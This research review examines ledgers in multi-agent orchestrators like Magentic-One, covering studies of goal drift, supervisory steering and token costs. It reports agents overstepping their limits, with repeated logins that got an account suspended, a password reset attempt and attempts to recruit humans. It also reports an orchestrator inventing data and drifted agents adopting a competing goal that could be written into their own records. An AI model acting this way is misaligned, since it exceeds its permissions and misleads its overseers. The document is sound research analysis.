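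The follow-up tests on what causes drift matter more for ledgers. If agents drift because the goal is too far back in the context, restating it nearby should help. Arike and colleagues conclude, however, that the agents were mainly imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with a nonsense sentence, drift rose with the number of replies. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. But it implies that a reminder of the goal has to outweigh the influence of a long record of the agent doing something else.

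However, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, though most of these differences weren't statistically significant either. Claude's reasoning may have contained reminders of the original goal that helped the weaker model return to it.

The models also had to state their goal at the end of the run, and GPT-4o mini usually gave one that matched the competing goal. An orchestrator that had drifted like this could write the new goal into its ledger, and its later entries would all be consistent with that goal. A program or a second model could catch the change only by comparing the ledger with a copy of the user's request that the orchestrator can't edit.

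### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon and colleagues repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps of pressure, all of them showed zero or near-zero drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The prompt was even more explicit than the forceful one from 2025, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores of 0.51 to 0.93.

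The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten more steps, one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. The system prompt still stated the correct goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer history that included a change of goal.

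This effect depends heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably there after the same kind of takeover. The emergency room experiments used five seeds each, and the fund experiments used ten.

The takeover results qualify Liu's finding that an agent does as well with its predecessors' full record as with its own memory, because Liu's agents had all been working on the right task. If an earlier agent has drifted, its full record gives the next one a long example of the wrong behaviour. A ledger that keeps the user's request and the checked facts but omits the history of actions might protect the next agent, though Menon and colleagues didn't test this.

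Even a clean ledger would have to describe the current state of the work, in this case a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. After the longer history, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. GPT-5-mini improved most when the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget the agent had to use. A ledger may therefore need to state both the objective and what the next agent should do about work that doesn't fit it.

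Changing the record may not be enough to redirect an agent either. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without mentioning it in the conversation. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old one. Some models could also continue with an old goal if a harness updates the ledger when the user changes the request but doesn't mention the update in the conversation.

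### When a subgoal displaces the goal

An agent can drift without any outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal taking priority over the overall goal. In one example, an agent's first search identified the actress it needed to answer a question, but the agent then ran three more searches on the same film. In another, a verifier kept rejecting answers that already met the request, because it gave more weight to its own job of accepting only answers beyond doubt than to the overall goal.

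Their remedy is a separate steering agent that reads the overall goal and the work so far. After each step, it makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene. If it decides to, it reasons at more length and writes the agent a correction. The researchers compared this with having the same supervising model write a plan at the start or verify the answer at the end. The agent doing the task used Qwen2.5-7B, and the scores are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks, with the planning and verification averages calculated from the published results:

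| Supervision | Score without training | Score after training the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | Not applicable |
| Plan at the start | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Verification at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Steering during the run | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The initial plan, the closest of the three to a task ledger, added only 1 point without training. Steering resembles a progress ledger in its timing. Magentic-One's orchestrator also compares the work with the request at every step, but only to decide whether the job is finished, while the steering agent judges whether the work is still on course. The results suggest that this judgement helps if the supervisor has learned when to intervene.

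In a team of five specialised agents, an untrained supervisor that steered at every handoff lowered the average score by 7.1 points and raised the number of agent turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points when it steered at every handoff. A developer who adds a sixth question to the progress ledger, such as "Does this step serve the request?", therefore can't assume that an ordinary model will answer it well.

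Both the scores and the training reward were based on whether the answers were right, so the steering agent may have learned to suggest better searches as well as to correct drift. Some of what Shen and colleagues call drift is repetition, which Magentic-One's loop question already covers.

Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, infer resistance to drift even less directly. In their system, a planner sets one subgoal at a time and an executor carries it out. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the Llama-3.1 8B version scored 67.6% on familiar types of task, compared with 60.5% for the best competing system and 23.2% for ReAct. It also held up better on harder tasks, which need longer interaction, and the paper presents this as robustness to "objective drift".

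That inference is weak because a harder task gives an agent more opportunities to fail in every way, including by choosing actions the environment doesn't allow. Park and Kwon count invalid actions and unproductive loops as signs of drift, so an executor that has simply learned the valid commands would appear to drift less. On unfamiliar types of task, the same version scored 30.7%, below its closest competitor's 34.4%. In an ablation, the full system had a clearly higher median score than a single model that chose actions without setting subgoals, so dividing the task this way probably helps. But the full system's planner and executor were also trained separately, and the scores measure task performance rather than drift.

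### Is there a test with and without a record?

Bai and colleagues measured drift more directly by reviewing logs of runs that lasted hours and went through several rounds of context compaction. They divided each run into quarters, sampled operations from each quarter, and had a language model judge whether each one still served the task and whether it followed the agent's original plan. Over full runs, 96% to 100% of operations by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 served the task.

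On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its plan in every sampled operation in the first half of the run but in only 91.4% in the last quarter, though all its operations still served the task. Most of the work outside the plan belonged to additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. A check against only the original plan would have wrongly reported drift, which is a good reason to update a task ledger when the scope changes.

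Kimi K3 had the lowest rate on large tasks, 84.5%, in the first quarter, when it would have forgotten least. Most of its violations were of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when it was supposed only to plan. These figures depend on the reviewing model's judgement. Every run had a written plan, so the study can't show how much the plan helped.

No published test appears to compare how far agents drift from a user's objective with and without a ledger like Magentic-One's. In the closest study, *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, independent researcher Arjmandi (2026) removed the stored plan from an agent playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

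In Arjmandi's system, the language model can only propose goals, theories and actions. An ordinary program keeps the record and accepts a theory only after a prediction made in advance matches what happens in the game. The program also turns accepted goals into a plan, which the acting model consults at each step. To measure drift when the agent had no stored plan, the program still worked out what the plan would have been but hid it from the agent. A step counted as abandoning the plan if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target.

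The abandonment score was 0.00 with the stored plan and 1.00 without it. Removing a different component, which linked each goal to the objects it concerned, left the score at 0.00.

The difference is as large as it could be, but it comes from only one game with three runs per version, and the score was undefined in one of the runs without the plan. The measure also makes a large difference likely, since an agent that can't see the plan has little chance of following it, even though its actions might be just as sensible.

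More importantly, the test measured whether the agent kept to the system's own plan. The system never completed a level in 52 runs, with or without the plan, so following the plan perfectly did not measurably help with the larger objective of winning the game. Arjmandi reports this failure prominently and does not claim that the design improves performance.

### The right objective by the wrong steps

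Even with both ledgers, Magentic-One's agents took some of the steps that most worried its developers. During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to one of the WebArena sites. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In a few other cases, agents tried to recruit people to help. They tried to post on social media and to email a textbook's authors, and once drafted a freedom-of-information request to a government body. Fourney and colleagues report that these attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because human observers stopped them.

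The agents overstepped in these cases without drifting from their goal. Resetting the password would have helped them do the task, and a textbook's author might well know the answer to a question about the book. A ledger can guard against overstepping only if it also lists forbidden steps, preferably as explicit prohibitions like those that worked in Sun and colleagues' handoff notes. An orchestrator that repeatedly records no progress may even become more likely to try something drastic.

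Anthropic tried a different way to keep an agent on its objective in Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius runs a small shop. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and did badly financially. For the second, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to pressure Claudius to perform better. Seymour Cash had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", which pair goals with measurable outcomes.

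According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. This is what one would expect if the targets worked. But Claudius also received other new tools, including one that let it collect payment before ordering goods, so the shop's better results can't be credited to the manager alone. The Decoder calls the effect of the new hierarchy mixed and reports that the AI "struggled with authority".

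## What does the bookkeeping cost, and when does an orchestrator pay?

Supervising an agent costs money whether or not it keeps the agent on the user's objective. An orchestrator with a ledger adds the cost of writing and rereading the ledger, checking its entries, and running several agents, each with its own context. Most published figures combine these costs, which makes the ledger itself look more expensive than it is.

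### What it costs to fill in a ledger

Suppose an orchestrator has a task ledger of 1,500 tokens, and each turn adds 800 tokens to the conversation. After every turn it fills in a progress ledger, and to do that it reads the task ledger and the whole conversation so far. The call after turn *n* reads 1,500 + 800*n* tokens, so over 30 turns the calls read

30 × 1,500 + 800 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 45,000 + 372,000 = 417,000 tokens.

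Writing the ledgers is much cheaper. If each one is 200 tokens long, the orchestrator writes 6,000 tokens in the whole run. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o's prices as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the reading costs about $1.04 and the writing about $0.06.

Much of that reading would happen without a ledger, since the simple orchestrator in Microsoft's 2024 ablation also had to read the conversation to choose the next speaker. Compared with an orchestrator like that, the ledgers add 45,000 tokens of reading and at most 6,000 of writing, which cost about 17 cents. A single-loop agent reads its history and acts in the same call, so the whole $1.10 is extra compared with running one.

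A context reset reduces the number of tokens read during the run. If the orchestrator replans after turn 15, clears the conversation and writes a new task ledger of the same length, the calls in each half of the run read 118,500 tokens. The total is 237,000, which is 43% fewer than without the reset. Two extra calls to reflect and replan would add back about 27,000 tokens, since each would read the ledger and the first 15 turns. The team may also lose a useful finding in the reset, like Market C in the Lincoln Park example.

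### What caching changes

These totals assume that the provider charges full price for every token. Suppose that, with prompt caching, tokens in the unchanged start of a prompt cost a tenth of the usual price. If the task ledger stays at the top of the prompt and each turn's text goes at the end, only 25,500 of the 417,000 tokens are new:

| Design | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
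|---|---|---|
| No reset | 417,000 | 64,650 |
| One reset after turn 15 | 237,000 | 48,000 |
| No reset, but the top of the prompt changes every turn | 417,000 | 417,000 |

Caching reduces the reset's savings from 43% to 26%, so there is less financial reason to clear the context. The risk of context rot remains because the model still has to use the whole text.

The order of the prompt affects cost more than the reset does. Updating a record at the top of the prompt every turn costs more than six times as much as adding each update at the end. Magentic-One's two ledgers suit caching well because the task ledger changes only when the system clears the agents' contexts anyway, and the progress ledger can go at the end of the prompt.

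A real system may save less. If a worker takes several minutes, the provider may drop the cached text before the orchestrator's next call. Workers with different instructions also share little text, so the provider charges full price for each worker's context at least once.

### The record, the checks and the workers

The token counts for LongHorizon-Harness come closest to separating the three costs. Ma, Huang and colleagues report what share of the tokens the manager, the auditor and the workers used. Multiplying these shares by the total gives each role's use as a multiple of everything the baseline agent used:

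| Benchmark | Manager | Auditor | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 0.06 (2.8% of the total) | 0.45 (19.4%) | 1.79 | 2.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, output tokens only | 0.07 (2.0%) | 0.89 (24.8%) | 2.64 | 3.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.06 (8.1%) | 0.29 (38.1%) | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The manager, which keeps the record, cost 6% to 7% of the baseline on all three benchmarks. Checking cost four to twelve times as much as the manager. The manager costs little partly because it reads only the request, the record and the audit reports. Magentic-One's orchestrator reads the whole conversation, so it probably accounts for a larger share of the cost.

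Most of the variation in token use comes from the workers. On Terminal-Bench they used 59% fewer tokens than the baseline, presumably because each began with a short context, and this saved more tokens than the auditor used. On OSWorld they used far more tokens than the baseline, which had no command line.

The harness's effect on token use also depends heavily on the model. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, the harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's average use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task. With Claude Opus 4.7, it lowered the average from 16.5 million to 11.1 million, and use fell on 13 of the 17 tasks. Ma, Huang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model fulfils its contracts in fewer rounds. A weaker one may need many attempts. Qwen's use on one task, `mines_solve`, rose from 6 million to 97 million tokens, which accounts for almost a quarter of its average increase.

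Qwen with the harness scored 0.733 on these games, while Opus without it scored 0.680. Qwen with the harness also used about twice as many tokens, so it would be cheaper only if Qwen cost less than 48% as much per token as Opus.

### Magentic-One against a single agent

Fourney and colleagues report that a typical Magentic-One task costs several US dollars and takes tens of minutes. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how much a simpler agent would cost and how long it would take on the same task.

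*AgentX* (Tokal, Jha and colleagues, 2025) compared Magentic-One with a ReAct-style single agent and with the researchers' own design, also called AgentX, which divides a task into stages and plans each one separately. All three systems used GPT-4o mini for three short jobs: summarising a web search, plotting share prices and summarising a research paper. The researchers replaced Magentic-One's usual workers with one agent for each set of tools.

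The average number of input tokens for one of the web searches, on uses of edge devices, depended heavily on where the tools ran:

| Design | Tools on the researchers' computer | Tools on a cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 54,688 | 9,821 |
| AgentX | 22,488 | 14,370 |
| Magentic-One | 25,194 | 22,061 |

Magentic-One used less than half as many tokens as ReAct, the single agent, in the local runs, but more than twice as many in the cloud runs. The difference came from a tool description, not the cloud service itself. For the local runs, the researchers added a hint to the description that told agents when to fetch a full web page. ReAct kept every page in its history and reread it at each step, while Magentic-One and AgentX passed on summaries. Without the hint in the cloud runs, ReAct and AgentX stopped fetching pages, but Magentic-One continued. An orchestrator can therefore save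 tokens when tools return long texts and waste them when the texts are short.

Keeping a fact sheet and plan seems to have added few input tokens. For one research-paper summary, Magentic-One used 14,674 input tokens and AgentX used 14,026. Tokal and colleagues attribute the 648-token gap to Magentic-One resending its fact sheet and plan with every call, but with about five runs of each design, the difference could be due to chance.

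Magentic-One's failed runs cost more than its record-keeping. In the local tests, ReAct succeeded every time. Magentic-One succeeded in 75% of its web searches and 42% of its share-price runs, compared with 80% and 66% for AgentX. At 42%, it needs about 2.4 runs per success, so counting failures, each success costs about 2.4 times the price of one run. Magentic-One also shortened or invented some of the share data before plotting it. The tests used simple tasks and a small model, and ReAct, as a single agent, had the advantage of keeping all the data in one context.

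Magentic-One's web searches also included 30 seconds of delay outside the model and tools, compared with 0.1 seconds for ReAct. Tokal and colleagues attribute this delay to the AutoGen framework and their monitoring software, so it is weak evidence of how much time ledgers add.

### Paying for speed

Magentic-One is slow mainly because it gives one instruction at a time. Zhang and colleagues describe one GAIA question that took it six steps and three minutes, and another that took 20 steps and 13 minutes and ended in a wrong answer. At that rate of 30 to 39 seconds per step, the 30-turn run in the earlier illustration would take 15 to 20 minutes.

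Their system, M1-Parallel, shortens the wait by giving the same question to several complete Magentic-One teams at once. It can accept the first answer and stop the other teams, or wait for the teams to finish and have a model combine their answers. These are the results with GPT-4o on GAIA's 165 validation questions, compared with one team:

| Setup | Time | Cost | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
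| Three teams, first answer | 1.6 to 1.8 times faster | 1.7 to 1.8 times as much | About the same |
| Five teams, first answer | 1.8 to 2.2 times faster | 2.2 to 2.6 times as much | About the same |
| Three teams, combined answer | Usually slower | 2.5 to 3.4 times as much | About nine more |

When the first answer ends the run, all the teams stop early, so *n* teams that finish *s* times faster than one cost about *n*/*s* times as much. Three teams that finish 1.7 times faster therefore cost about 1.8 times as much as one. Going from three teams to five raises the cost by about 40% for a small gain in speed.

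Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for deliberately different plans. This worked no better than requesting a plan several times with the same prompt, probably because the model added unnecessary steps to make the plans different.

### How much more do several agents use?

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. It attributes the extra tokens to duplicated context, messages between agents, and summaries written for handoffs. Anthropic's earlier figures, from 2025, imply a ratio of 3.75, with multi-agent systems using 15 times as many tokens as a chat and single agents using 4 times as many. That comparison is less direct because people may give the two kinds of system different work.

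The guide also warns that several agents often take longer than one, although Anthropic had earlier reported that parallel work cut its research time by up to 90%. Both can be true because the 90% figure compares parallel searches with the same searches done one after another, while the guide compares a team with a single agent that does much less work in total.

Money may be better spent on a better model than on more tokens. In its BrowseComp analysis, Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

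### Google's comparison of five designs

If a team uses several times as many tokens as a single agent, its higher score may come from the extra computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by giving every design the same tools, prompts and budget. The latest version (2026) covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

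Each combination used one of five designs:

- **Single agent:** one model does everything in one loop.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three workers.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate with one another.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange messages.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.

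The centralised design is the closest to Magentic-One, though Kim and colleagues don't describe a ledger. These are the average success rates:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Centralised | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
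| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

An orchestrator was clearly better than a single agent on only one of the six, finance. A finance question divides easily among workers. One can study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings.

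In PlanCraft, by contrast, dividing the task created unnecessary work. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the grid and crafted the item. The centralised team used three workers, but only the third did anything necessary. The first looked up the recipe, which is instant, and the second checked the inventory, which everyone could already see.

When Kim and colleagues tried to equalise token budgets, the advantage of multi-agent systems on BrowseComp-Plus disappeared. This supports Anthropic's view that such systems search better mainly because they use more tokens.

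### Were the budgets really equal?

Kim and colleagues write that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but other details in the paper don't fit this. The single agent had at most 10 iterations, while the centralised team had up to 45 (five rounds, with three workers taking three iterations each per round). The single agent also had about 3.1 times as many successes per token as the centralised team. Since the two succeeded almost equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

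The matching may therefore cover only some of the tokens. If so, the teams' flat results are worse than they look, and part of the gain on finance questions may come from extra computation. The two software benchmarks also have only 20 tasks each, but the differences on Finance Agent and PlanCraft are too large to dismiss as noise.

The paper measures coordination overhead in turns. The single agent took 7.2 on average and the centralised team 27.7, so the overhead is (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285%. For the hybrid design it is 515%. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns *T* to the number of agents *n* as

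*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They fitted this to averages across designs that communicate in very different ways, so it is only a rough guide.

### Two meanings of error amplification

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and a centralised team by a factor of 4.4. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already fails 53% of the time.

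The figures are *trace-level* error amplification, an estimate, based on tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. *Task-level* error amplification compares failure rates:

failure rate of the team / failure rate of the single agent.

Based on the average success rates, the centralised team, which has an orchestrator, failed about as often as a single agent (a failure-rate ratio of 0.537/0.534 = 1.01), and the independent agents failed 18% more often (0.630/0.534 = 1.18).

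The trace-level figure is hard to interpret because independent agents have the highest value, even though they never communicate and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. In their statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on performance by itself after they accounted for other measures.

Their breakdown of errors is more relevant to ledgers. In 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, the baseline left out something it had already established. With an orchestrator to combine the results, the figure was 8.3%. The orchestrator added misunderstandings and conflicts between agents in 1.8% of cases, compared with 12.4% for the hybrid design. An orchestrator may therefore help a system keep track of what it has established, even when the system doesn't complete more tasks.

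### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The result they cite (*p* = 0.004) shows only that a single agent's success rate predicts how well other designs do on the same task. A separate term tests whether adding agents helps less as that rate rises, and it is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

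The rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, the decentralised team did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 34.4%, the orchestrator lowered performance. A single-agent score below 45% leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't mean the task can be divided.

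The full statistical model picked the best design for 87% of combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back. It did badly with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, predicting that the hybrid design would be best for all three, and it was best for none:

| Model | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
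| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The orchestrator scored higher than the single agent with every model here. If each score comes from the benchmark's usual 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 points, and only the gain with Gemini 3.0 Flash is close to that size. The rule also implies that orchestrators will lose their advantage on a given set of tasks as models improve.

### Which tasks are worth an orchestrator?

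A higher success rate justifies a team only if the extra completed tasks are worth more than the extra tokens. Suppose a single agent succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, while a team succeeds with probability *q* and costs *k* times as much. If a correct answer is worth *V* and a wrong one nothing, the team pays when

(*q* − *p*)*V* > (*k* − 1)*c*.

In the finance results, *q* − *p* is 0.282. If a single run costs 50 cents, a correct answer has to be worth about $3.50 to justify a team that costs three times as much, and about $16 to justify one that costs ten times as much. These questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, so a correct answer may well be worth that. On PlanCraft, the team succeeds less often, so no value of *V* makes it worthwhile.

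A task's difficulty alone doesn't reliably predict whether a team of agents is worth the overhead. Magentic-One was relatively strong on AssistantBench's hard tasks, but on GAIA it led only on the easiest level. A task can be hard for reasons an orchestrator doesn't address, such as a long chain of steps that each depend on the last.

Anthropic's later guide recommends several agents in three situations:

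- A subtask produces a lot of material (more than about 1,000 tokens) that is mostly irrelevant to the rest of the job.
- Parts of the task can run in parallel, as in a broad search.
- One agent would need too many tools, often 20 or more, or instructions that conflict.

Outside these cases, Anthropic says, the overhead of coordination usually outweighs the benefit. Some teams spent months building multi-agent systems, then matched their results by improving a single agent's prompt. Anthropic sells tokens, so it has little commercial reason to discourage customers from using more agents. For an agent with too many tools, it suggests a cheaper remedy, a search tool that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them, which can cut token use by up to 85%.

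Coordination costs also depend on how a developer divides the work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a team with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The guide recommends dividing tasks by the information they need, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. Checking is an exception, because a verifier can test a result without knowing how another agent produced it. But Anthropic says that strong orchestrators such as Claude Opus 4.5 can increasingly evaluate workers' results themselves, which would save much of the cost of an auditor.

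Developers who do use a team might save money by giving the orchestrator a weaker model. In Google's tests on BrowseComp-Plus, teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company scored slightly higher when the workers used the strong one: 42% against 37% for Claude, 23% against 18% for Gemini and 21% against 19% for GPT-5. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, and none of these teams matched one that used the strong model throughout.

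Caching also affects whether a worker saves money. In one of the guide's examples, a support agent looks up an order, adding 2,000 tokens of history to its context. A worker could read the history instead and return a 100-token summary. Suppose the worker uses 5,000 tokens in total. Without caching, it saves tokens if the support agent makes at least three more calls (2,000 × 3 is more than 5,000 + 100 × 3). If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the worker becomes cheaper only after 18 calls. In a shorter conversation, the worker is worth using only if 2,000 tokens of old orders would make the support agent's answers worse.
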